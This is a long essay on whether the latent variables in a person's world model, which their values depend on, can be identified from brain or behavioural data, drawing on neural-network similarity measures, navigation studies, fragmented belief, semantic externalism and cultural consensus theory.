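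In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture theory, they rotate a grid of filled and empty cells in small steps until the letter is upright. In his rival theory, they store a list of lines, lengths and angles, and change the angle of orientation in small steps. The steps in the two theories match, so the rival can reproduce response times equally well if each of its steps takes as long as its counterpart in the picture theory.

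Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One of his objections was that there may be no invertible function between the states of rival theories. This seriously limits the theorem, because its proof requires the rival to keep every distinction that the original keeps. A theory in which Ruth stores only the statement "Tom smiled" could not mimic one in which she stores a picture, because no function could recover how broad the smile was from the statement.

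Anderson himself thought efficiency might narrow the options. Programming languages have separate formats for lists, grids and text because each format makes some operations fast. If people turned out to process pictures much faster than sentences, a theory with a single format would have to assume that they process sentences more slowly than they could, for no reason. He expected such evidence to show at most how many formats people have, not what they are.

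He also made an exception for "decisive physiological data". Seeing a grid of cells in the brain laid out like the imagined object would count as direct observation. He thought this unlikely, and he found the indirect evidence of his time unconvincing. For example, the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones, but both halves might store statements and run different procedures on them. Golub and colleagues were able to use neural data to decide between two models in their cursor experiment, but most comparisons between models and brains lack that experiment's simple rule and complete recordings.

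### Three measures of similarity

In a typical comparison today, researchers show the same images to an animal or a person and to an artificial neural network. They record the responses in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each image. Each column of X contains the responses of one unit in the network, and each column of Y contains the responses of one neuron, or of one small volume of brain measured by a scanner. Three ways of comparing the tables are common.

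A linear encoding model predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's units. It uses the weights β that minimise

‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

where the second term discourages large weights. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual responses to images left out of the fit. Apart from the effect of the penalty, any invertible linear change to the network's units leaves the score as it was, because the weights can undo it.

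Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with the brain without fitting weights. For each pair of images, it calculates how different the two response patterns are, often as 1 minus their correlation, as in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026). It does this separately for the network and the brain, then correlates the two sets of differences. The changes that RSA ignores depend on how it measures difference (*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, 2026). With straight-line distance, it ignores rotation and overall scale.

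Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also ignores rotation and overall scale. After subtracting each column's mean, its linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose Ruth watches four clips of Tom, which combine high or low energy (+1 or −1) with high or low sociability, and has one neuron for each quantity. One network has units for the rotated quantities u and v instead. Another has the same two units as Ruth, but its energy unit responds three times as strongly. Without the penalty, and with straight-line distances for RSA, they score as follows:

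| | Encoding model | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with u and v | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network with a stronger energy unit | 1 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The first network gets a perfect score on every measure, although it has no unit for energy or sociability. This is the rotation problem of factor analysis again. The second network has exactly Ruth's variables but scores lower on RSA and CKA.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

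Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether measures of fit to brain data can identify the right model. They first used linear regression to test how well different networks predicted recordings from neurons in four areas of monkeys' visual cortex. Networks with very different designs did almost equally well. In three of the areas, the standard deviation of the networks' scores was only about 0.02. In the fourth, V1, the best networks were those built to copy known properties of V1.

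The networks might have been equally good models, or the scores might have been unable to tell them apart. To find out, Han and colleagues put an artificial network in the brain's place. They used six designs:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same local filters all over an image.
- CORnet-S is recurrent, meaning that it has feedback connections.
- ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which uses an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of the image.
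- MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between mixing information within and across patches of the image.

Each of the six network designs served in turn as the target, and all six were candidates each time. The candidate with the same design as the target was trained on the same images but from different random starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy. The conditions were much more favorable than in a real experiment, because the networks had no noise and Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units per layer, while single-neuron recordings usually cover a few hundred neurons in total.

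With linear regression, the right design had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong design scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. A researcher could have concluded that ResNet18 was most like CORnet-S and therefore had feedback connections, which ResNet18 lacks. CKA always ranked the right design first, although some wrong designs came close. When Han and colleagues included every unit in the target, the right design led by a large margin under CKA.

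The choice of images also affected how clearly the scores separated the right design from the wrong ones. Han and colleagues measured this separation with the index (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the right design's score and b is the average score of the wrong ones. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would give an index of 0.14. For every target, the index was higher with photographs and synthetic objects than with images of texture and noise, which the Brain-Score benchmark uses to compare models with the early visual areas V1 and V2. But there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of each other kind, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference.

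Han and colleagues then tried to identify only whether a target used convolution or attention, which sounds easier. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, leaving each target's exact design out of the candidates. This is closer to the situation with a brain, since nobody expects any current network to match a brain exactly. Across the three targets, CKA showed no significant difference between the two families in 15 layers, and regression showed none in 10.

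Higher scores may not help much in identifying the right model either. AlexNet predicted the monkeys' neurons about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, so even a correct model would score about the same.

All of this concerns a network's architecture, but different architectures can represent the same variables. Someone who mistook ResNet18 for CORnet-S might still be right about which variables it represents.

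The same difficulty arises with behavior. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used networks to simulate people's similarity judgments about sets of three objects, like those in the THINGS project, then checked which network best predicted the judgments after a linear adjustment to its features. With 20 candidates, the network that had generated the judgments ranked first about 80% of the time, however much data they added. With 30, it ranked first about 70% of the time. Both rates are far above chance, but the errors persisted because the adjustment let other networks closely match its judgments.

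### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had already tried neuroscience's methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. Early home computers used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Jonas and Kording had a complete map of the connections between its 3,510 transistors and a simulation accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

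They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which the games use in different ways, so it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". An analysis of the wiring was also misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types when the chip has only one.

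Brains differ from chips, and Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have told them more if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Even so, the experiment separates two of the aims of studying a world model, predicting behavior and finding the variables that explain it. Their simulation predicted everything the chip did, but neither it nor the analyses revealed the registers and adders that an engineer would use to explain the chip.

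### Different solutions to one task

Some problems really do have several solutions. Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed in 2004 that many different configurations of a neural circuit can produce the same behavior, and Han and colleagues cite this result as a warning.

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) created such a difference on purpose. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra goal that pushed each unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. They then compared each kind with ordinary networks. The average RSA score was 0.958 for ordinary networks and 0.961 for specialised ones, and the average CKA score was 0.976 for both. But a measure of how the task is divided among the units fell from 0.958 for ordinary networks to 0.502 for specialised ones.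 The specialised networks also did worse on heavily blurred digits, classifying 28% correctly, compared with 32% for ordinary networks.

The scores were similarly insensitive in recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring most scores close to their maximum. RSA and CKA also stayed high whether the chosen neurons covered the whole range of response types or came from a few clusters. This evidence is weaker because it compares samples from one population, not two brains that work differently.

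*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) argues the opposite, that hard tasks leave few good solutions. Its first theorem gives a way to solve the rotation problem. Suppose one network has units for energy and sociability and another has units for u and v. Networks usually pass each unit's value through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The first network's outputs then bend where energy or sociability is zero, while the second's bend where the two are equal or opposite. No weighted sum of the second network's outputs can bend in the same places as the first's. A linear map can therefore match the two networks before the nonlinear step but not after it.

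So if two networks match linearly at two successive layers, and the task depends on those bends, the individual units in the earlier layer must also match, apart from their order and scale. If the task requires at least 60 such units in a layer of 100, at least 60% of the units must match. A second theorem covers minimal networks, which are roughly those without redundant units. If two of them match linearly at the last layer, their units also match in the earlier layers, with vanishingly rare exceptions.

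Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarity between brains and well-trained networks is probably inevitable, and that the choice of measure matters less than people think. They also explain that RSA and CKA can give low scores to networks with the same units because both measures are sensitive to the number of copies of each unit. In the example with Tom's clips, nine copies of the energy unit would have the same effect as tripling its response.

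Their theorems do not contradict the digit experiment, since recognising digits is easy and nothing forced those networks to be minimal. It is unknown whether the theorems apply to brains. Yamins and Nayebi say researchers still have to test whether brains are minimal and whether learning avoids the exceptions. The argument also depends on the assumption that the brain and the network solve the same task. This is plausible for recognising objects but less so for judging a friend's mood, where Ruth may have settled on a mistaken method that works well enough for her.

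### Making rival models disagree

Han and colleagues suggest testing rival models on images designed to make their predictions differ, instead of averaging over images on which they mostly agree. For example, one part of an image can change how a unit responds to a distant part if the network is densely connected, but not if it has only local connections. Suppose a unit responds with 1 to the left part alone and 1 to the right part alone. A response of 3 to both together would show that the parts interact, which images of single parts could not show, however many were used.

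Images cannot distinguish models that respond identically to every image, such as the two formats for Ruth's belief, but changing her brain activity directly might. Suppose an experimenter could raise the stored quantity by a fixed amount. If her brain stores the odds that Tom is happy, adding 1 would take her from 44% to 64% sure after a dinner without a smile, and from 82% to 85% after a dinner with one. If it stores the logarithm of the odds, a boost that produced the same change after a dinner without a smile would take her from 82% to 91% after a dinner with one. Anderson's proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that experimenters control only the stimulus. But the test works only if the boost is the same size each time. If stimulation had a stronger effect on neurons that were already active, stored odds could give the same results as stored logarithms.

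Another remedy is to use measures that allow less adjustment. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tested how well various measures separate families of networks, using d′, the gap between two groups of scores relative to their spread. Linear encoding models reached 2.09 and CKA reached 3.91. Among methods that map one network's units onto another's, those that try to match individual units did best, followed by those that allow only rotation, then those that allow any linear change. However, matching individual units requires recordings of individual neurons, and primate V1 alone has about 35 million neurons.

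Even the most permissive measure can rule out some models. If a network carries no information about Tom's energy, no weighted sum of its units will predict a neuron that tracks his energy. The remaining models carry similar information about the clips Ruth has watched, and any of them would adequately predict her neurons' responses to similar clips. But they may divide that information into different variables. If an AI mistook u for Ruth's estimate of Tom's energy, it would conclude that she thought he was more energetic whenever she had only found him more sociable.

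## Does one person have one world model?

So far we have assumed that Ruth has a single model of Tom. But she might use one model at dinner and another when she plans her week. An outsider who pooled data from both situations would then recover a blend that she never uses. Research on navigation and on people's understanding of nature gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

### A maze that no flat map fits

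Someone who knows their way around a town could have that knowledge in several forms. A Euclidean map gives every place a position in one flat space, which fixes the distance and direction between any two places. A topological graph contains only the paths that connect places. A labelled graph adds rough path lengths and turning angles, which don't have to be consistent with one another.

In a real town the true lengths and angles are consistent, so the three are hard to tell apart. *Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) tested people in a virtual hedge maze that could not exist. Participants walked around a real room wearing a headset. At two places in the maze, a hidden "wormhole" moved them 6 or 10 metres to a different corridor and turned them 90 degrees. The view was the same on both sides, so they saw no jump.

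In a simplified example, the cactus is 4 metres north of home and the bookcase is 4 metres east of home. On a flat map, the cactus must be 5.7 metres north-west of the bookcase. But someone who walks 2 metres north from the bookcase goes through a wormhole and arrives at the cactus. Unlike a flat map, a labelled graph can include all of these measurements.

Twenty people learned the wormhole maze and 19 learned an ordinary version. They explored for eight minutes, then practised walking from home to each of eight objects along corridors without wormholes, which gave them enough information to build a correct map. The two groups learned about equally fast.

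Half of each group then had to find routes between objects. Where a wormhole offered a shorter route, people took it 84% of the time, while people in the ordinary maze took the corresponding corridors 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues infer that people had learned path lengths, but habit may explain some of these choices. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* (Muryy and Glennerster, 2021) found that people's choices at junctions in similar mazes depended partly on which turns had led them to a target before.

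The other participants took shortcuts, which are more informative. When they reached their starting object, the maze vanished, and they walked straight towards where they remembered the target. Their average error was 4 degrees in the ordinary maze and 37 degrees in the wormhole maze, where they veered towards where the target would be if they had gone through the wormhole. A full shift would have been 45 degrees, which in the simplified example means heading north instead of north-west. The directions people took from one object to another and back should have been opposite, but were 75 degrees off. In a second experiment, 11 people remembered two neighbouring targets in reverse order in 66% of cases. Only one participant across both experiments reported noticing anything odd.

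Warren and colleagues conclude that people had a labelled graph and worked out each shortcut by adding up the lengths and turns along a remembered route. They suggest that recognising the cactus resets a person's sense of position, so the person never compares the two places where it has appeared.

Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, defended the flat map. They took a labelled graph of the wormhole maze and shifted its places around on a plane until the distances and angles fitted as well as possible, which gave a distorted but consistent map. For the first experiment, the map's predictions were off by 15 degrees on average and the graph's by 12. For the second, the map's were off by 2 degrees and the graph's by 6. Neither difference was statistically significant. Warren and colleagues had rejected distorted maps because people placed the same object at two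 positions in the room. Baumann and Mallot replied that a person's map doesn't have to use the room's coordinates.

Baumann and Mallot also argue that the map is simpler, since it takes 82 numbers to specify and the graph takes 162. This is less convincing, because these numbers came from the layout of the maze and not from fitting people's behavior. The procedure also found two maps, and they used the one that predicted people's behavior better, although the other fitted the maze better. Their result shows that a flat map could explain the shortcuts, but it doesn't show that people have one.

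*Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (McAvan and McNamara, 2026) provides more direct support for maps. Half of the 64 participants learned two virtual rooms that each measured 4.1 metres across but secretly overlapped, so together they took up only 7.2 metres. Afterwards, these participants arranged the objects on a screen as if the rooms were nearly square and didn't overlap. When they pointed from one remembered object to another, their average error was 82 degrees for directions that the overlap had reversed, compared with 17 degrees for people who had learned ordinary rooms. The people who learned the overlapping rooms seem to have replaced the impossible layout with a possible one.

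Yet the same people walked to the hidden objects about as accurately as the other group, with an average error of 0.34 metres compared with 0.32. To walk to an object, they needed to know only the layout of the room it was in, while many of the pointing questions involved both rooms. McAvan and McNamara conclude that people keep consistent maps of small areas within a larger, inconsistent map. Peer, Brunec and colleagues suggest in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* that one person may have both maps and graphs and use whichever suits the place and the task.

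### Old theories under new ones

People may also keep theories that contradict each other. Young children tend to think that the sun goes round the Earth and that plants are not alive, and most learn otherwise at school. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) tested whether the old theories survive by asking 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The childhood and scientific theories give the same answer for half of the statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun".

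The students made more mistakes on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects. In astronomy, for example, they got 34% of these wrong, compared with 17% of the others. They also took 0.1 to 0.6 seconds longer to answer, although this difference was statistically significant in only eight subjects. Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger study in 2012 that tested 150 students on 200 such statements, according to Scientific American. Shtulman concluded that scientific knowledge masks early intuitions rather than replacing them, as reported in Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*.

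Some of the mistakes probably reflect ignorance. On the conflicting statements about evolution, the students in the 2011 study were right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. The delay on correct answers is better evidence, but a person with only one theory might also hesitate. Coral is a less typical living thing than a fish, so even someone who has only ever had the scientific concept of life could take longer to classify it.

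Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 students a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter. Their accuracy on conflicting statements in the subject they had studied rose from 81% to 92%, but the delay shrank no more than in the other subject. Shtulman and Young infer that both answers still came to mind and that the lesson helped students choose between them. However, the delay could also have persisted because items such as coral are atypical living things, which a short lesson would not change. Shtulman and Young also cite a study in which science professors showed the same delay, though each professor was an expert in only some of the subjects tested.

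According to research that Shtulman and Valcarcel cite, people with Alzheimer's disease accept explanations that healthy adults of the same age reject but young children accept, such as that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink. They do so even when they have plenty of time to answer. This suggests that they had kept the childhood theory since childhood, although patients who had lost the scientific explanation might instead have found the simpler one plausible when they heard it.

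### Separate predictions about one film

In *Fragmentation and multithreading of experience in the default-mode network*, Yazin, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) looked for separate models in the brain. The default-mode network is a set of connected regions that many researchers associate with memory, imagination and thinking about other people. Yazin and colleagues analysed fMRI scans of 111 people watching a short film. Three other groups, of 18 to 21 people each, watched the film and pressed a button whenever their beliefs changed about the situation, the characters or where the action was heading.

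These changes mostly happened at different times, and each kind coincided with activity in a different part of the prefrontal cortex. The lower part was most active when beliefs about the situation changed, the front when beliefs about characters changed, and the upper part when beliefs about the action changed. Yazin and colleagues also found evidence that the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, combines the three kinds of prediction. The main results held for 52 people who listened to a story.

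This is a division by subject matter, and a single model can have parts in different brain regions. If Ruth's brain works this way, she may use one region to keep track of where she and Tom are and another to keep track of how he feels, but she could still have only one belief about his feelings. To show that she had two models of Tom's mood, a study would have to find that she held two conflicting beliefs about it. The button presses also came from different people than the scans, so the study is evidence about typical viewers and not about any one person's model.

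### Fragmented belief

In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis described a conflict of this sort in his own beliefs. He had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Like the measurements in the wormhole maze, these beliefs don't fit together on any flat map. Lewis thought he could hold all three because his beliefs were divided into fragments. Each fragment was consistent, different fragments guided him in different situations, and none contained all three beliefs.

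Andy Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can be useful. If people tend to believe what they see or hear before they check it, keeping their beliefs partly separate prevents one mistake from affecting all the others. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo later proposed describing a person with a table of what information is available to them for each purpose. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but immediately recognise that "dreamt" is one.

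On this account, what Ruth believes about Tom depends on what she is doing. Suppose she uses model A at dinner and model B when she plans her week at her desk. After seeing the same smile, she is 82% sure at dinner that he is happy, but only 56% sure at her desk. At least three explanations of this pattern keep a single world model, or at least don't require her to store two.

### One larger model

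We could describe both fragments, and the rule for switching between them, as one larger model with Ruth's situation as an extra variable. A single model could cover both sequences in the study by Török and colleagues in much the same way. This kind of description can never fail, because some such model fits any behavior.

The claim that a person has one larger model becomes testable if we require that model to be coherent. Suppose Ruth thinks models A and B are equally likely to be right. Both give a 68% chance that Tom smiles, so seeing him smile doesn't favour either model, and she should then be 69% sure that he is happy. She should be equally sure at dinner and at her desk, unless her location gives her information about Tom. If her beliefs are fragmented, she might pay £8 at dinner for a ticket that is worth £10 if Tom is happy, then sell it at her desk for £6, losing £2 whatever his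 mood.

Another test is to tell Ruth at dinner that Tom smiles out of politeness. If she has one coherent model, she would also use this information at her desk. If her beliefs are fragmented, it might affect only what she thinks at dinner. Researchers would also need to know what makes her switch from one fragment to another. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* reports that very little is known about when people apply scientific theories and when they apply everyday ones.

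If the fragments disagree only about how likely Tom is to be happy, Ruth still values the same thing, his actual happiness. The problem is harder if they disagree about what happiness is. Suppose that at her desk in the afternoon she counts Tom as happy if he is satisfied with his life, and at dinner she counts him as happy if he is cheerful in company. If he is offered a fulfilling but lonely job abroad, she wants him to take it when she is at her desk and to stay when she is at dinner. The larger model would correctly predict both preferences, but an AI that acted on it would encourage Tom in the afternoon to take the job and in the evening to stay.

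### One model, used imperfectly

Ruth might instead have one coherent model but too little time or attention to use it properly. Baumann and Mallot similarly argue that, in navigation, someone with a consistent map can still judge distances inconsistently if they read the map in a biased way.

If this is right, giving Ruth more time and a reason to be careful should make her answers at dinner and at her desk agree, even if she learns nothing new about Tom. If her beliefs are fragmented, thinking for longer in either place should leave the difference between her answers unchanged. Reminding her of both sets of beliefs at once would be a less useful test, because it might make her answers agree in either case. McAvan and McNamara gave people unlimited time to arrange the objects and asked them to be as accurate as possible, but people still produced the wrong layout. Haste therefore can't explain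 that error, although a single mistaken map could.

On this view, Ruth's values depend on the variable in her coherent model, and her hasty answers are mistakes. This seems right in some cases. Someone who wants to protect living things but hesitates over whether coral is alive presumably wants coral protected. Biology can settle that question, but no science can settle whether Ruth should care more about Tom's cheerfulness or his satisfaction. If she thinks it over and chooses one, she may be changing her model, in which case her answer doesn't reveal what she valued before.

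### Variables built on demand

The third possibility is that the variable doesn't exist until someone asks about it. On Warren and colleagues' account, people calculate the direction from the bookcase to the cactus when they need it, rather than storing it, and in an inconsistent graph the result depends on the route they use. In the simplified example, adding up the legs through home gives north-west, and going through the wormhole gives north. Similarly, Ruth may have no standing opinion about whether Tom is satisfied with his life, and may form one from whatever memories come to mind when she is asked. This goes further than Wentworth's lazy evaluation, in which the model determines the answer before anyone computes it.

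An experimenter could test this in the maze by reminding people of one route just before they take a shortcut. The reminder should change their direction if they calculate it from a route, but not if they read it from a single map. Shortcuts should also be slower and more variable when the remembered route has more legs, since each leg adds error.

The experimenter could ask Ruth about Tom's job or his friends before asking how satisfied he is. If she builds her answer on the spot, it should depend on which question came first. Fragmented beliefs could have the same effect, because the first question might determine which fragment she uses. But answers from two fragments should cluster around two values, while answers built from memories should vary more smoothly with what she has just recalled.

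If Ruth builds the variable on demand, an outsider can at most recover her memories and the way she combines them. An AI that asked whether she would like Tom to take the job would influence her answer by how it asked. She might favour the move if the AI started with his career and oppose it if the AI started with his friends. The AI could ask in many ways and record all her answers, but someone would still have to decide which to act on.

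## Is the world model behind values individual or collective?

Ruth may have her own idea of happiness, but she shares the word with millions of other people. When she says she wants Tom to be happy, she might mean happy by her own standards or happy in the sense English speakers give the word. An outsider needs to know which she means to decide whose world model to recover.

The input to a person's values could be a variable in her own world model, as Wentworth assumes. It could instead be a variable in a model that her community holds collectively, including parts she has never learned. Or her values could depend only on the part of her model that other people share.

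### Elms, gold and arthritis

The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His concept of each was the same, roughly a common deciduous tree. Yet by "elm" he meant elms, so something other than his concept must determine which trees the word applies to. He explains this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some people can recognise elms and everyone else relies on them. He compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

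Values can depend on this division of labour. Putnam points out that most people who wear a gold wedding ring want it to be real gold, though few could test it. Suppose an outsider recovers everything Ruth uses to recognise gold, such as its colour and weight. A good fake would pass all her tests, but she still wouldn't want it. An AI buying her a ring should use a metallurgist's test, which she has never heard of.

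Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, made a similar argument about thoughts. A patient knows many true things about his arthritis and fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts this. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body, experiences and behavior up to that conversation, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments like the one in his thigh. There he uses the word correctly, but it doesn't mean arthritis. He has no other word for arthritis either, so Burge concludes that he has no beliefs about it.

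If Burge is right, an outsider can't fully identify a person's latent variables from data about that person alone. Even a perfect record of the patient's behavior and every neuron in his brain would be the same in both communities. To find out what he fears, the outsider would also have to study how doctors use the word.

One reply is that the patient has the same variable in both communities, something like "the disease that doctors call arthritis". Similarly, Ruth's model of gold might include an instruction to ask an expert. An outsider who recovered her model would find the instruction and could follow it. Her values would then depend on her own model, but working out what they require would take other people's knowledge.

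People don't defer like this about everything. Putnam says some words, such as "chair", involve no division of labour, and "happy" seems closer to "chair" than to "gold". If psychologists announced that anyone who scores above 30 on a certain questionnaire is happy, Ruth might disagree.

Putnam also argued that the physical world helps to determine what words mean. In 1750 nobody knew that water was H₂O, but he thought the word "water" already excluded any other liquid that looked and tasted the same. This fits the view that Ruth's values depend directly on Tom's real state of mind. But the argument relies on samples of water sharing a hidden structure, and happy people may not share one.

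### Gaps in what people know

People's own models of how things work often lack detail. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people overrate their understanding of things like sewing machines and tides, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults notice the error when they try to give an explanation, and that they judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent.

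People manage partly by relying on what others know. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, suggests that people have skeletal frameworks that they fill in as needed, and some ability to judge whose knowledge to trust. Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach call this a community of knowledge.

Gaps in people's understanding can affect what they say they want. Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman asked people to explain in detail how political policies work (abstract quoted in Kling, *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*). People became less sure that they understood the policies, and their attitudes became more moderate. Listing reasons for their preferences did not have these effects. The attitude someone reports might therefore depend on whether they were first asked to explain how the policy works.

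People often don't notice where their knowledge ends, which is a problem for the idea that Ruth's model includes an instruction for when to ask an expert. Burge's patient thought he knew what arthritis was, and deferred only when the doctor corrected him. Ruth's instruction may therefore be only a willingness to accept correction, which an outsider could miss unless someone corrected her.

However, these studies are about people's understanding of how things work. Someone can know little about river ecology and still be sure they want fish in the river. Gaps in that understanding are a good reason to consult experts about a policy's effects, but a weaker reason to replace a person's idea of what matters.

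### How many concepts share a word?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a concept people have. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one the name of one of ten animals or ten American politicians. Someone given "finch" might be asked whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each participant judged all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians twice, and also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

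Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to group the roughly 90 people who had judged each word. They assumed that people in the same group would give the same answers apart from noise, and the model added a group only if it explained the answers sufficiently better. People repeated their own earlier answer 88% of the time, and the researchers used this figure to set the expected noise. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed suggested that there could be as many as 50 versions of some concepts in the population.

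Counting groups can make people seem more different than they are. If 80% of people were in one group, the chance that two random people were in the same group would be at least 64%, however many small groups there were. In the study, that chance ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

People were mostly unaware of these differences. They expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of whether the true figure was near zero or near 80%.

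In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features of two animals or two politicians. Their answers gave similar numbers of groups, 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

The two experiments are good evidence that people have stable differences in what they associate with a word, but weaker evidence that they mean different things by it. One person may compare penguins to whales because both swim, and another to chickens because both are birds, but they can still agree on which animals are penguins. Marti and colleagues also acknowledge that people might differ over the meaning of "graceful" rather than over seals.

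If Ruth wants penguins protected, her associations with them hardly matter, because biologists can say which birds are penguins. But no comparable experts can say what counts as happiness, so differences in what people associate with it could be differences in what they want for Tom. Even everyday words may have unclear boundaries. The linguist William Labov found in the 1970s that people don't all draw the line between cups and bowls in the same place, which complicates the view, discussed in *Avoiding Conflict*, that people understand a word like "spoon" in more or less the same way.

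### Recovering shared answers

If a group does share some knowledge, a researcher can recover it from people who each know only part of it. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced a method for this, called cultural consensus theory, for anthropologists, who often ask questions about a culture without knowing the right answers. The theory assumes that each person knows the answer to any question with a fixed probability, called their competence, and otherwise guesses.

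Suppose two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.6 answer true-false questions. They both know the answer to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the questions, so they agree on those. On the other 52%, at least one of them is guessing, so they agree half the time, which adds 26%. Their answers therefore match on 74% of questions. A researcher who knows only the match rate M can correct it for guessing and recover the product of the competences:

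2M − 1 = D₁D₂, or 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48.

One pair of people gives one equation with two unknowns, but three people give three equations with three unknowns. If the corrected match rates are 0.48 for persons 1 and 2, 0.40 for persons 1 and 3, and 0.30 for persons 2 and 3, then D₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. Person 1's competence is therefore 0.8, and the others' are 0.6 and 0.5. (The equations would also allow all three to be negative, but the model rules this out.)

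Each person's competence determines how much weight their answer gets. Including lucky guesses, these three people are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time. If person 1 answers "true" and the others answer "false", the odds of "true" are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.25/0.75) = 0.75, so there is a 57% probability that the correct answer is "false".

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. The competences estimated from agreement alone had a correlation of 0.93 with those based on the students' actual scores, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. It got the other one wrong because it finds what a group believes, including its shared mistakes, and most of the students thought the star of *Spartacus* was Burton.

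The method's main assumption is that one answer key applies to everyone. It also assumes that people answer independently and that the questions are equally hard. If these assumptions hold, differences in competence should explain nearly all of who agrees with whom. Researchers check this with a factor analysis of the corrected match rates. The first factor should be positive for everyone and several times larger than the second.

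In Guatemala, 24 people said which of 27 diseases were contagious. The first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, so these people apparently shared an answer key. But when 23 people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative loadings on the first, so the group apparently didn't share a key. The other 12 people didn't share one among themselves either.

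The answer key is more reliable than the estimates of who knows most. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* examines whether differences in estimated competence reflect real differences in knowledge. Even if all 41 students had been equally competent, luck over 40 questions would have given their competence scores a standard deviation of about 0.14. Romney and colleagues observed a standard deviation of 0.19.

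An answer key also contains much less than a world model. An outsider could learn from it that people in the Guatemalan town think measles is contagious and arthritis isn't, but not what they think contagion is or how it works.

### Factors that exist in nobody

Psychologists identify personality factors such as extraversion by measuring many people and finding which traits vary together. It is tempting to think that such a factor is a quantity inside each person, but it may only describe how people differ from one another. Here is a made-up example:

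| | Evenings out, quiet week | Sleep per night, quiet week | Evenings out, busy week | Sleep per night, busy week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 6.5 hours | 3 | 5.5 hours |
| Tom's sister | 3 | 7.5 hours | 5 | 6.5 hours |
| Tom | 5 | 8.5 hours | 7 | 7.5 hours |

Suppose that people who go out more also sleep more on average, but that each person sleeps less in the weeks when they go out more. A researcher who compares people with one another will find one factor, perhaps "wellbeing", that accounts for both going out and sleeping. An AI that encouraged someone to go out more in order to raise their "wellbeing" would make them sleep less.

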